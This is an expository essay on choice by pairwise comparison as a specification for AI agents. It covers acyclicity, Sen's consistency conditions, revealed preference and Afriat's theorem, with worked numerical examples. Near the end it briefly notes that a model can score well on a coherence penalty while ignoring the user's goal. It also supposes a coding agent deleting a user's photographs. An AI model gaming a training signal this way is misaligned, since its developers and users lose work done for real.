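# Choosing among candidates by pairwise comparison as a specification for AI agents

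## The parts of a choice made by comparison

An AI agent takes actions, such as running code or placing orders, rather than only producing text. Its builders must specify how it chooses among possible actions. They usually do this with a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. The agent then takes the action whose outcome has the highest number, or the highest average number if the outcome is uncertain. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), which criticizes this approach, found utility maximization, stated or implied, in 87% of the alignment papers it sampled.

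Choice by pairwise comparison needs no such numbers. The designer supplies a finite list of options, a procedure that picks the better of any two, and a rule that turns the results into a choice. Most of the theory is much older than AI and comes from economics, voting theory and philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) traces the study of how preferences fit together back to Aristotle's *Topics*.

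### Menu, comparator and choice rule

The options, or candidates, may be plans, answers or actions, as long as the agent can take only one of them. A menu is the set of candidates open to the agent on a given occasion. Something (a search procedure, a language model that samples several drafts, a person with a list) has to draw up the menu from the situation, and this step can introduce errors. Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, model an AI agent as a function that returns one option for every menu, but the agent may misread the menu. In their example, a user asks for the most interesting paper on political polarization from the economics literature and gets one from the *Annual Review of Political Science*, because the agent drew the boundary of economics more widely than the user did. Such an agent may return the wrong paper even if it ranks papers exactly as the user would.

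The comparator takes two candidates and returns either the better one or a probability that the first is better. It must be computable, so it can be a formula, a simulation or a language model instructed to judge. Four candidates make six pairs, and n candidates make n(n − 1)/2.

A comparator can use only the information it receives. Daniel Hausman's *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* makes this point about people. Nobody simply prefers "a cup of coffee" to "a bottle of beer" or the reverse, because the preference depends on the hour, the weather and the meal, so the description of each option has to include everything that matters to the person choosing. The comparator also receives no information about the other available options. It treats A and B the same way whether or not C is available, so C can affect the choice between them only through the choice rule.

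The choice rule takes the menu and the comparisons on it and returns a candidate, a set of candidates, or a lottery, in which the agent draws a candidate according to assigned probabilities. The rule can simply choose the best candidate when there is one. In *Preference-based choice functions*, Hansson asks for a method that yields reasonable choices from every pattern of preferences, including those with missing comparisons or cycles. Two designers who use the same menu and comparator can disagree about which method to use, and their agents will then act differently.

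### Terms for patterns of comparisons

Here, "prefers A to B" means only that the specified agent's comparator returns A. Some philosophers hold that preferences are states of mind and that machines have none. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even on this view a machine's behaviour can have the structure of choice by preference.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strict preference | The agent ranks one candidate above another, and so not the reverse | Tea over coffee |
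| Indifference | The agent counts two candidates as equally good | Two identical cups of tea |
| Completeness | Every pair has an answer: one is better, or the two are equal | With tea, coffee and juice, an answer for all three pairs |
| Transitivity | Whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C | Tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and so tea over juice |
| Cycle | A chain of strict preferences that returns to its start | Tea over coffee, coffee over juice, juice over tea |
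| Acyclicity | The preferences contain no cycle | Tea over coffee, coffee over juice, indifference between tea and juice |
| Tournament | A set of candidates in which every pair has exactly one winner | Tea beats coffee and juice, and juice beats coffee |
| Condorcet winner | A candidate that beats every other candidate on the menu | Tea, in the tournament just above |

The example for acyclicity is deliberately not transitive, because transitivity would require tea over juice. A tournament without cycles, however, must be transitive. If A beats B and B beats C, then either A beats C or C beats A, and a win for C would create a cycle, so A must beat C.

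Economists usually impose transitivity on the relation "at least as good as", which covers both preference and indifference. This is more demanding than transitivity of strict preference alone, and it can fail even when nobody seems confused. The encyclopedia's example is a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker who likes coffee unsweetened cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups and so is indifferent between them, yet clearly prefers the first cup to the last. This violates transitivity without creating a cycle of strict preferences.

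Completeness requires a comparison of every pair of candidates, which is more than a single choice needs. Someone who knows that she prefers A to each of B, C, D and E can choose A without ranking the other four. Some comparisons may also have no answer. A person may be unable to say whether the death of one friend is worse than the death of two acquaintances, and more reflection may not help. This differs from indifference, which would mean judging the two equally bad.

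Comparators tend to hide cases where a judge has no view on a pair of candidates. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that the preference data behind current AI systems generally come from people who had to pick one of two alternatives and could not answer that the two were incomparable. It calls the procedure flawed from the start. Whether or not that is right, such data are complete because the questionnaire required a choice, so their completeness is not evidence that the judges had a view on every pair.

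### Verdicts, probabilities and a four-candidate example

Some comparators return only a verdict, the name of the better candidate. Others return a probability, which can mean different things. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers one response to the other. Under this definition, a value of 0.60 may mean that six people in ten always pick A. The same value could also describe a single judge who picks A on six occasions out of ten.

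Checking whether a probability exceeds one half turns it into a verdict, but the probability can't be recovered from the verdict, because 0.55 and 0.90 produce the same one. Developers often make this conversion on purpose. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems take the majority vote on each pair and discard the rest as noise.

Suppose an agent has drafted four plans, A, B, C and D, and its comparator is a language model whose answer on a given pair varies from run to run. Each entry below is the probability that the comparator picks the row's plan over the column's plan. The two entries for a pair add up to 1 because this comparator returns no ties.

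| | over A | over B | over C | over D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| **B** | 0.40 | – | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| **C** | 0.35 | 0.10 | – | 0.55 |
| **D** | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.45 | – |

The margin of one candidate over another is the probability that the comparator prefers the first minus the probability that it prefers the second. For A over B, that is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. The other margins are 0.30 for A over C, 0.40 for D over A, 0.80 for B over C, 0.60 for B over D and 0.10 for C over D.

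No row in the table has every entry above one half, so there is no Condorcet winner. A loses to D, B loses to A, C loses to A and B, and D loses to B and C. If we keep only the winner of each comparison, the table becomes a tournament in which A and B win two comparisons each and C and D win one each. It contains three cycles, in which each candidate beats the next and the last beats the first: A, B, D; A, C, D; and A, B, C, D. A rule that picks whichever candidate no other beats therefore picks nothing from this menu.

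Whether the comparisons single out a candidate depends on the menu as well as the comparator. Without D, candidate A beats both of the others, and without A, candidate B does. Removing only B or only C leaves three candidates that form a cycle.

The numbers also cannot be the vote shares of a crowd whose members each hold a transitive ranking. Anyone with such a ranking can agree with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over D" and "D over A", so the three shares could add up to at most 2. Here they add up to 0.60 + 0.80 + 0.70 = 2.10. For a crowd to produce this table, at least a tenth of its members would have to agree with all three statements, which is circular. It is more natural to read the table as describing a single comparator with variable output.

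### Why ask for comparisons and not scores

Comparing options does not require a common scale. Hausman imagines someone who lists her options on lined paper, with better ones on higher lines and equally good ones on the same line. Any numbers that rise with the lines represent her preferences, so 3, 2, 1 works as well as 100, 5, 1. Such numbers are ordinal, meaning that only their order has meaning. For the gaps between them to mean something too, the judge has to supply more information. The standard method, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, derives the gaps from preferences between gambles over the outcomes. A designer who asks only which of two plans is better does not need that information, and does not have to worry whether one judge's 8 out of 10 is another's 6.

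A designer cannot avoid trade-offs by asking for comparisons. If one plan is cheaper and the other safer, the judge still has to weigh money against safety, and does so for each pair without stating how. The encyclopedia describes this kind of intuitive weighing as practical but lacking an efficient way to keep decisions consistent. Scores guarantee a consistent order, because if A scores higher than B and B higher than D, then A scores higher than D, regardless of the judge's reasoning. No set of scores could reproduce the verdicts in the table above, because they form a cycle, and some candidate would have to score higher than itself. A designer who asks for comparisons therefore has to accept that they may not produce a ranking.

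Comparison also has a practical appeal because judges often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to mark either one. This is plausible, but the evidence people usually cite supports a slightly different claim. Halpern and colleagues write that humans are far better at recognizing acceptable behaviour than at formally stating what makes it acceptable. This supports showing people finished answers instead of asking them to write rules, but a judge can recognize a good answer equally well when rating it. Whether comparing works better than rating is a separate empirical question.

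Developers began training language models on human comparisons because rules for good responses are hard to write down. Annotators pick the better of two responses to a prompt, and developers fit a scoring function, called a reward model, to those picks. The developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

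### Revealed preference and its three uses

A ranking can also be derived from choices. According to Hands, in *The Road to Rationalization*, economists of the 1870s explained what people buy by the pleasure they expected from it, and those of the 1930s and 1940s replaced quantities of pleasure with rankings alone. In "A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour" (1938), Paul Samuelson objected that even the most modern analysis showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept", and he proposed to start from what consumers choose. If a shopper takes A when B is also available, A ranks above B, and a consistent shopper will take B only when A is not available. Samuelson showed that, some technicalities aside, choices that meet a consistency condition of this kind are enough to construct a complete and transitive ranking. The approach was later called revealed preference. The name is a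 little misleading about Samuelson's aim, which was to do without mental states rather than uncover them. Today economists mostly use the method to infer a ranking from observed behaviour, or to test whether any ranking fits.

That is the describing use, which can go wrong when the observer doesn't know what the chooser believes. In Hausman's example, Romeo takes poison in the tomb although he could still elope with Juliet. He believes she is dead, so an observer who ignores that belief would wrongly conclude that he prefers death to eloping with her. A choice reveals a preference once the observer knows which options the chooser believed were available.

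Completeness and transitivity can also be used to judge an agent. Hausman points out that one standard textbook presents them as assumptions about what people prefer, while another presents them as requirements of rationality. Experiments that find intransitive preferences in people are evidence against the assumption but not against the requirement, just as people's mistakes in arithmetic are not evidence against its rules. Only an argument about what rationality demands could refute the requirement. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes that kind of argument, rejecting both the view that people maximize a utility function and the view that rational agents must do so.

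A designer specifying an agent starts with the comparisons and derives the choices from them, instead of inferring the comparisons from choices. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) assumes that a designer's goals amount to a preference relation between any two probability distributions over histories of what the designer observes, and then states the conditions under which a numerical reward reproduces that relation. Because the ranking is given, no observer has to infer it and risk getting it wrong. Romeo's problem still arises in another form, though, since a comparator that misjudges where a plan leads will rank it wrongly.

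Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to this use as well. They argue that AI systems should follow norms suited to their role, such as those of a good assistant, because a person's preferences change over time and depend on context. This objection is stronger against a comparator that imitates one user's momentary preferences than against pairwise comparison itself, since a designer can also build a comparator that returns whichever plan better fits the role's norms.

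The cycle in the example raises a different question for each of the three uses. Suppose an agent follows the majority verdicts: it takes A when the menu is A and B, B when the menu is B and D, and D when the menu is A and D. An observer cannot describe these choices with a ranking of A, B and D, because no ranking produces them. Whether the agent is irrational depends on whether rationality requires transitivity, which philosophers dispute. The designer can leave that dispute open but still has to decide what the agent does when A, B and D are all on the menu.

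## When pairwise comparisons settle every choice

The simplest choice rule returns all unbeaten candidates, those that no other candidate on the menu beats. In the four-plan example, the rule returns A from the menu {A, B, C} and nothing from {A, B, D}, whose members form a cycle.

The rule returns at least one candidate from every finite menu exactly when the strict preferences contain no cycle. If there is a cycle, its members form a menu on which every candidate loses to another, so the rule returns nothing from that menu. If there is no cycle, a search can start from any candidate on a finite menu and repeatedly move to one that beats the current candidate. The search can't return to an earlier candidate, because that would complete a cycle, and the menu is finite, so it must stop at an unbeaten candidate. On {A, B, D}, the search never stops, because D beats A, B beats D and A beats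 B.

The proof requires a finite menu. If the candidates are all possible sums of money, a larger sum beats each one, so no candidate is unbeaten even though there is no cycle. The proof does not require transitivity or completeness, so an agent can follow this rule without ranking the whole menu, even when there are ties or missing comparisons.

### Conditions that link one menu to another

A designer can also start from the choices and ask whether any set of comparisons could have produced them. This check is useful because a rule can look reasonable on each menu separately even when no set of comparisons could produce all its choices. The candidates that a rule returns from a menu are called the choice set. If the choice set has several members, the rule accepts any of them, and the agent needs a further step to pick one.

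The oldest condition on choice sets is Samuelson's, now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference. He wrote it for shoppers who buy exactly one basket of goods. Border (2012), in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*, counts four ways to extend it to choice sets with several members, all of which agree when the choice set has only one. The usual version is Kenneth Arrow's, from 1959. Under this version, if a menu offers both A and B and its choice set contains A but not B, then B cannot be in the choice set of any menu that contains A.

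The economist Amartya Sen used three further conditions, alpha, beta and gamma, in a 1971 paper. Each relates the choice from one menu to the choice from a larger or smaller one.

| Condition | Requirement | Choices that violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak axiom | If a rule chooses A and rejects B on one menu, it never chooses B when A is available | A from {A, B, C}, but B from {A, B, D} |
| Alpha (contraction consistency) | A candidate in the choice set stays there when other candidates leave the menu | A from {A, B, C}, but B from {A, B} |
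| Beta | If a choice set contains both A and B, the choice set of any larger menu contains both or neither | A and B from {A, B}, but only A from {A, B, C} |
| Gamma (expansion consistency) | A candidate in the choice sets of several menus is in the choice set of their union | A and B from {A, B}, A and C from {A, C}, but only B and C from {A, B, C} |

Alpha is the easiest condition to accept. An agent that picks the train from a list of a train, a bus and a flight has no obvious reason to switch to the bus when the flight sells out. According to Border, John Nash used alpha in his theory of bargaining, under the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives", and Herman Chernoff proposed it as a test for statistical decision procedures.

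Beta adds a further requirement. If an agent would accept either the train or the bus, it must not accept only the train once a flight is added to the list. Gamma extends choices from small menus to larger ones. If the train is acceptable against the bus and also against the flight, it must be acceptable when all three are available.

### Recovering the comparisons from the choices

Suppose a rule returns at least one candidate from every finite menu. It satisfies alpha and gamma exactly when, for some strict preference relation, it always returns the unbeaten candidates. *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior* (Tyson, 2005) attributes this theorem to Sen and proves a version of it.

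A beats B if the rule returns only A from {A, B}. If the rule returns A from a larger menu, then by alpha it also returns A from every pair of A and a rival on that menu, so no rival beats A. Conversely, if no candidate on the menu beats A, the rule returns A from each of those pairs, perhaps together with the rival. The pairs together make up the whole menu, so by gamma the rule returns A from the whole menu as well. The rule therefore returns exactly the unbeaten candidates. The relation cannot contain a cycle, because the rule would then return nothing from a menu of only the candidates in that cycle, and it always returns something.

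Conversely, suppose a rule returns the unbeaten candidates. Removing candidates from a menu can't add one that beats A, so alpha holds. If nothing on either of two menus beats A, nothing on their union does, so gamma holds too.

Choices from pairs therefore determine all other choices. With four candidates, the choices from the six pairs determine the choices from all eleven menus of two or more candidates. With ten candidates, the choices from 45 pairs determine those from all 1,013 such menus.

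The second theorem replaces gamma with beta. A rule that makes a choice from every finite menu satisfies alpha and beta exactly when it always picks whatever ranks highest on the menu according to a single complete and transitive ranking. Gray's *Choice Functions and Revealed Preference* states the theorem this way, while Border uses the weak axiom, which is equivalent to alpha and beta together under these assumptions.

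The argument for transitivity starts by defining "A is at least as good as B" to mean that the rule returns A from {A, B}, alone or with B. Suppose A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as D. The rule must return at least one candidate from {A, B, D}.

- If it returns D, then by alpha it also returns D from {B, D}. It returns B from that pair as well, so beta requires B to be in the choice set of all three.
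- If it returns B, the same reasoning on {A, B} puts A in the choice set of all three.

In every case the rule returns A from {A, B, D}. By alpha it also returns A from {A, D}, so A is at least as good as D. The argument uses only menus of two or three candidates, and Border notes that the theorem does not require larger ones.

The drinks from the earlier table show how the two theorems differ. Someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice, and is indifferent between tea and juice. The unbeaten rule returns both tea and juice when they are the only options, but only tea when coffee is added, because coffee beats juice. The rule satisfies alpha and gamma here but violates beta.

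An agent can ultimately take only one candidate. If a rule always returns exactly one, beta holds because no choice set has two members, so alpha alone guarantees a ranking. But a careless tie-break can make a consistent rule violate alpha. Suppose the agent in the drinks example breaks ties in favour of juice. It then takes juice when the menu is tea and juice, but tea when coffee is also available. Breaking ties in favour of tea avoids the problem, because the agent's choices then follow the ranking tea, coffee, juice, which agrees with both strict preferences. Such a ranking always exists when there are finitely many candidates and their strict preferences contain no cycle, so the designer can use one to break ties.

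Both theorems assume that the rule gives an answer for every menu. Economists who study purchases never have that much data, and Border concedes that such theorems are useless to them. The assumption is more reasonable for a designer, because an agent's rule has to cover any menu that might come up.

But checking a rule only on pairs is not enough. In one of Border's examples, the chooser takes x over y, y over z and z over x, and is never offered all three at once. No pair of options appears on more than one menu, so the choices satisfy the weak axiom despite the cycle. The conflict appears only when the chooser must pick from all three.

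Choices can also be consistent without being good. Border imagines someone with a great fear of odd numbers, who prefers $2 to $1,001 and $1,001 to $1. This ranking satisfies every condition in the table.

### Why a cycle rules out contraction consistency

Suppose the comparator returns A over B, B over D and D over A. Suppose also that a rule agrees with the comparator on every pair and returns something from {A, B, D}.

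- If it returns A, alpha requires it to return A from {A, D}, but the comparator picks D there.
- If it returns B, alpha requires it to return B from {A, B}, but the comparator picks A there.
- If it returns D, alpha requires it to return D from {B, D}, but the comparator picks B there.

So contraction consistency fails whatever the rule returns, even if it returns a set, because the argument applies to each member separately. A rule that returns all three plans violates contraction consistency three times. The proof assumes nothing about how the rule works internally, so a more sophisticated rule would fail too. Tyson proves more generally that if a rule returns at least one candidate from every menu, and never one that another candidate on the menu beats, the preferences cannot contain a cycle.

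A designer whose comparator cycles therefore has to give something up. One option is to let the agent disagree with the comparator on some pairs. In the cycle of A, B and D, the narrowest verdict is A over B, with a margin of 0.20. Overruling it leaves the ranking B, D, A, and an agent that follows this ranking satisfies all the conditions. However, the agent then picks B from {A, B}, although the comparator picks A in 60% of runs. Any method that gives each plan one fixed score also has to overrule at least one verdict in the cycle.

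The designer can instead let the rule return nothing on some menus. The unbeaten rule then satisfies both alpha and gamma. In the example, it returns a candidate on eight of the eleven menus: all six pairs, {A, B, C} (where it returns A) and {B, C, D} (where it returns B). For the other three, the agent needs a default, such as asking a person. Doing nothing is another possible default, but it also has consequences. If the agent can wait, waiting arguably belongs on the menu as a candidate, and the comparator should then compare it with the plans.

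Most of the rules in the later sections give up contraction consistency, which lets whoever draws up the menu influence the choice. Suppose an agent following such a rule picks D from {A, D} but A from {A, B, D}. Someone who wants A can then get it by also proposing B, even though the agent does not pick B.

*Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (Brandt and Harrenstein, 2009) replaces alpha and gamma with versions that apply to the choice set as a whole. Under its version of alpha, if a rule returns a set from a menu, it must return the same set from any smaller menu that still contains all of it. A rule that returns A, B and D from the four-plan menu must therefore return all three when C is no longer available, but it may return only D from {A, D}. This weaker condition prevents rejected candidates from influencing the result when they leave, but allows the result to change when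 a chosen candidate leaves.

Contraction consistency can also fail without a cycle. Tyson models satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for taking an option that is good enough but not necessarily the best. In his model, an agent may notice fewer of its own preferences as the menu grows. In one example, an agent choosing from four options worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 accepts those worth 1, 2 or 3. When the option worth 0 is removed, the agent notices more of its preferences and accepts only the option worth 3, even though those worth 1 and 2 are still available. An AI agent that saves computation by skipping comparisons on long menus could violate contraction consistency in the same way, even if its comparator never cycles.

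### Unbeaten candidates and best candidates

A best candidate is at least as good as every other candidate on the menu, while an unbeaten candidate is one that loses to none of them. If the comparator answers every pair, the two are the same, because a candidate that does not lose must win or tie. If some pairs have no answer, a candidate can be unbeaten without being best.

Border describes someone choosing between a holiday in Cork, Ireland, and one in Ayr, Scotland, with no feeling about how the two compare. Both holidays are unbeaten, and neither is best. A rule that selects only a best candidate returns nothing, while a rule that selects every unbeaten candidate returns both.

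On this menu, the unbeaten rule also returns both holidays for someone who is indifferent between them. Adding a slightly improved option, such as the Cork holiday with a €50 voucher, can distinguish indifference from an inability to compare. Someone indifferent between the original holidays should prefer Cork with the voucher to Ayr. Someone who can't compare the original holidays may still be unable to compare Cork with Ayr, even with the extra €50.

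In the second case the unbeaten rule returns Cork with the voucher and Ayr, but no longer returns plain Cork. This violates beta, because plain Cork and Ayr were both acceptable on the smaller menu. Alpha and gamma still hold, since the unbeaten rule depends only on strict preferences. Missing comparisons are less disruptive than cycles. They prevent the agent's choices from following one complete ranking, but the rule always returns at least one option.

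Nishimura and Ok (2018), in *Preference Structures*, use two relations to separate confident verdicts from guesses. The first contains only the rankings the agent is sure of. It is transitive but may be incomplete. The second records what the agent picks from every pair, so it is complete but may contain cycles. They also require that if the agent picks A over B, and is sure that B is at least as good as D, it must not prefer D to A. The same applies if the agent is sure of the first comparison instead of the second. The agent therefore cannot be sure of any verdict in a cycle of three.

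A designer can use this requirement to check any confidence threshold. Suppose the designer of the four-plan agent counts a verdict as sure when its probability is at least 0.85. Only B over C qualifies, at 0.90, and the requirement holds. If the threshold is 0.75, B over D also qualifies, at 0.80, and the requirement fails because A beats B and B is surely better than D, yet D beats A. A high probability from the comparator is therefore not enough to make a verdict sure in Nishimura and Ok's sense.

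In Nishimura and Ok's model, the agent first discards every candidate that is surely worse than another on the menu. With the threshold at 0.85, it discards C and keeps A, B and D, which form a cycle, so the shorter menu still has no best candidate. Nishimura and Ok acknowledge that a best candidate may not exist even among three options, and they add a separate rule for that case.

### Choosing in stages

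An agent with fifty drafts might compare them in batches of ten and then compare the winners. Whether the batches affect the result depends on whether the agent's choice rule is path independent. Suppose a designer divides a menu into parts, which may overlap, applies the rule to each part, and then applies it again to the combined choices. The rule is path independent if, for every menu and every such division, the final choice set is the same as when the rule is applied once to the whole menu. *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice* (Plott, 1973) gives several sets of axioms for this property.

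A rule that follows a complete and transitive ranking chooses the same candidates whether it picks from the whole menu at once or picks from separate batches and then from the batch winners. Any candidate at the top of the whole menu is also at the top of its own batch, so it reaches the final round and wins there.

Path independence implies alpha. Suppose the rule returns A from a large menu. Split that menu into two batches: any smaller menu that contains A, and the remaining candidates. A can be in the final choice set only if the rule returns it from its own batch, so the rule must return A from the smaller menu.

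The proof about cycles therefore also applies here, so a rule that follows a cycling comparator on pairs cannot be path independent. Any of the three plans can win, depending only on which pair an agent compares first. If it compares A with B and then the winner with D, it ends up with D. If it starts with B and D, it ends up with A, and if it starts with A and D, it ends up with B.

Even without a cycle, the unbeaten rule's result can depend on how the candidates are split into batches. In the drinks example, the rule returns only tea when it's applied to all three drinks at once. If tea and coffee are in one batch and juice is in the other, tea and juice win their batches, and the rule then returns both because neither beats the other. The first stage removed coffee, the only drink that beats juice. This can't happen when strict preference is transitive, because any drink that beats coffee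 then also beats juice.

A rule can also be path independent without matching any set of pairwise comparisons. In Border's example, the rule returns both members of every pair from x, y and z, but only x and y from all three. Every way of dividing the menu leads to x and y, so the rule is path independent. But z never loses on a pair, so pairwise comparisons can't explain why it is rejected from the full menu, and gamma fails. A designer can accept such a rule if the only requirement is that considering candidates in batches doesn't change the result, but not if every rejection must be justified by pointing to a better candidate.

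### Menus that carry information

All these conditions assume that a candidate is the same thing on every menu. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, objects that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside it, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. He calls the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused".

Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, discuss two of Amartya Sen's examples. In the first, a guest at dinner can take the last apple in the basket or take nothing, and she takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one. She rejects the apple in favour of nothing on the smaller menu and does the reverse on the larger one, which violates both alpha and the weak axiom. Her choices still make sense, because she is following a rule of good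 manners.

In the other example, a distant acquaintance invites someone to tea, and the person accepts. If the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, the person stays at home, because the offer of cocaine gives them information about the host, and so about what going there for tea would be like.

A common reply is to describe the options more fully. Brandt and Harrenstein do this for a modest person choosing a piece of cake by defining each option as a piece together with the pieces left for other people. The dinner guest's options then become taking an apple and leaving another, taking nothing, and taking the last apple. If she ranks them in that order, both of her choices follow from one transitive ranking.

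Bossert and Suzumura handle the tea in a similar way. The guest prefers tea at a house presumed free of cocaine to staying at home, and staying at home to tea at a house where people use it. Using cocaine comes last. When the host mentions only tea, the house could be of either kind, and the guest may reasonably take the chance. When the host also offers cocaine, the house must be the worse kind, so the guest stays home. This explanation needs more than a ranking of outcomes, because the guest must also judge a choice whose outcome is uncertain.

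Redescribing options makes claims of consistency less testable. If each option's description includes the whole menu, no option ever appears on two menus. An apple from a basket of one and an apple from a basket of two become different options. Alpha, beta, gamma and the weak axiom all compare what happens to the same candidates on different menus, so no behaviour could violate them, and any guest would count as consistent whatever she did.

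Bossert and Suzumura also propose a solution that leaves the options as they are. A norm lists which candidates the agent may not choose from which menus, and the agent chooses the best of the rest. For the dinner guest, the norm forbids only taking the last apple. She can then always prefer an apple to nothing.

Explaining choices by a norm can also lose its content. Bossert and Suzumura require the norm to leave at least one candidate on each menu, but they do not restrict where it comes from. An observer could therefore explain any choices by forbidding every candidate the agent did not choose and treating the chosen ones as equally good. Bossert and Suzumura do not endorse such arbitrary norms, but their conditions allow them. The explanation has content only if the norm is fixed before the observer sees the choices.

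The designer of an AI agent can decide in advance which facts about the menu belong in an option's description. "Leaves none for others" is a good one to include because it recurs with apples, cake and seats on a train, so the agent's choices in one case can conflict with its choices in another.

Sen's examples do not justify the failure of alpha that a cycle causes. The second apple changes what it means to take the first one, and a fuller description of the options would include that change. If the presence of B in the four-plan example provides information about A or D, the designer should add it to the descriptions of those plans, and the new comparisons may no longer form a cycle. If it provides no such information, an agent that switches from D to A when B is added does so only because of its choice rule.

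## Inferring an AI system's ranking from its choices

The theorems of the previous section use a rule's choices from every menu. An observer of a working agent sees far fewer choices and usually can't look inside the comparator, but she can still test whether the choices she sees fit a ranking. For each observed menu, she draws an arrow from the candidate the agent chose to every candidate it rejected. If no chain of arrows leads back to its start, some strict ranking fits every observed choice.

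To find a ranking that fits the choices, she puts a candidate with no arrow pointing at it in first place, removes it, and repeats with the rest. If the arrows form no cycle, such a candidate always exists, for the same reason that the unbeaten rule always returns a candidate. Every chosen candidate ends up above the ones the agent rejected for it. Conversely, if the agent follows a strict ranking, every arrow points down that ranking, so the arrows cannot form a cycle.

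The strong axiom of revealed preference requires that the arrows contain no cycle. The weak axiom excludes only cycles of two candidates, so the three-option cycle in Border's example satisfies the weak axiom but violates the strong one.

A violation is weaker evidence when the agent's output varies from run to run. In the four-plan example, the agent's usual choices rank A above B and B above C. But if the observer records only one run on each pair, she gets a cycle with probability 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.35 + 0.40 × 0.10 × 0.65, which is about 0.22. To find out what the agent tends to choose, she has to offer each menu many times.

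### Several rankings can fit the same choices

Suppose the agent takes A from {A, B} and B from {B, C, D}. The arrows from chosen to rejected options run from A to B, B to C and B to D. So A comes first and B second, but the choices don't show which of C and D ranks higher. Two strict rankings fit these choices, A > B > C > D and A > B > D > C.

The two rankings predict the same choice on ten of the eleven menus with two or more plans, because a consistent agent takes A or B whenever one of them is there. They differ only on {C, D}, so larger menus can't distinguish them. In general, an observer needs at least n − 1 choices to identify a strict ranking of n candidates, because she can't tell the order of two neighbours in the ranking until she has seen the agent take one over the other. If she controls the menus, n − 1 choices are enough. She offers all the candidates, removes the one the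 agent takes, and repeats with the rest.

Someone who only observes an agent can't control which options it chooses among. She sees how it ranks its bad options only when no good ones are available. This may be rare in testing, but it is arguably when the ranking matters most.

### Choices from a budget

Purchases need a different test, because a budget allows infinitely many combinations and some may be equally good. Suppose an agent spends €10 a week on coffee and tea for an office. In the first week, coffee costs €2 a packet and tea €1, and the agent buys four packets of coffee and two of tea. In the second week, the prices are swapped, and it buys two of coffee and four of tea. Each week, the other week's basket would have cost only €8. The agent therefore chose each basket over the other when it could have bought the other and had €2 left to spend, which no buyer who always wants more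 of both goods would do.

The generalized axiom of revealed preference excludes such records. Basket X is revealed at least as good as basket Y if the agent bought X when it could afford Y, or if a chain of such purchases connects X to Y. The axiom requires that the agent then never bought Y when X cost less than the agent spent. Unlike the strong axiom, it permits a cycle in which every rejected basket cost exactly what the agent spent, since the baskets may all be equally good.

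Afriat's theorem, from 1967, says that a finite record satisfies this axiom exactly when some utility function makes every purchase the best one the agent could afford. The function can always be continuous, increasing and concave. To check, the observer looks for a utility level u and a positive number λ for each purchase, so that every pair of purchases s and t satisfies

u(s) − u(t) ≤ λ(t) × (cost of basket s at t's prices − cost of basket t at t's prices).

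In the office example, the two inequalities are u(2) − u(1) ≤ −2λ(1) and u(1) − u(2) ≤ −2λ(2). Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ(1) + λ(2)), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

When the inequalities have a solution, they usually have many, so the utility function is not unique, just as the ranking of C and D is not. Some of its features can't be inferred from any number of purchases. For example, budget data can never show that an agent's utility is not concave, because whenever any reasonable utility function fits the data, a concave one does too.

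### Penalizing inconsistency in training

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using such theorems to evaluate and train language models. A developer generates budget problems, asks the model to spend the money, and measures how far its answers depart from the axiom, without having to label any answer right or wrong. Answers satisfy the axiom if and only if they are consistent with maximizing some utility function, so a model that satisfies it on a set of problems has passed every test of utility maximization that those answers allow.

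The measure is the critical cost efficiency index. The observer shrinks the budgets in her comparisons just until the contradictions disappear, and the index is the fraction of each budget that remains. In the office example it is 0.8, because at 80% of €10 the agent can only just afford the other basket. The penalty is 1 minus the index, here 0.2. The index can equal 1 even though the axiom fails, if a rejected basket cost exactly the full budget. Andrews proves that drawing the prices at random from a continuous range avoids this flaw with probability one, as long as the model spends its whole budget and treats each problem separately.

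He describes two further penalties of the same kind. The first penalizes a model's probabilities when a bettor could guarantee a profit by combining bets at those probabilities, as when the model gives both rain and no rain a 60% chance. The second applies to choices among investments whose returns depend on uncertain events, and is zero when a single set of beliefs and a single utility function explain all the choices.

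Andrews does not report training a model with any of these penalties, and the results he cites from other people's work are mixed. Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 on the efficiency index in four domains, better than human subjects, but they used only two goods and fairly few budgets. In another study, telling a model to act as a biotechnology expert or an economist made it violate the axiom substantially more often. The closest thing to a test of the training idea involved a forecasting model, which predicted consumers' choices better after its developers fine-tuned it on artificial data that satisfied the axiom.

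A model can also easily get a low penalty without doing what the user asked. A model that always spends half its money on each of two goods satisfies the generalized axiom, even if the user asked for as much coffee as possible. Andrews says that coherence does not restrict what a model pursues, and he offers the penalties as a supplement to other training signals.

### Choices depend on beliefs

All these methods assume that the observer knows what the agent was choosing between. Hausman objects that choices reveal preferences only to someone who already knows the chooser's beliefs, and he illustrates this with Romeo in the tomb. AI agents raise the same problem. If a coding agent deletes a folder of the user's photographs, it may rank losing them above keeping them, or it may have classified the folder as temporary files. The record of choices is the same in both cases, but the developer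 would have to fix the agent's ranking in the first and its classification of files in the second.

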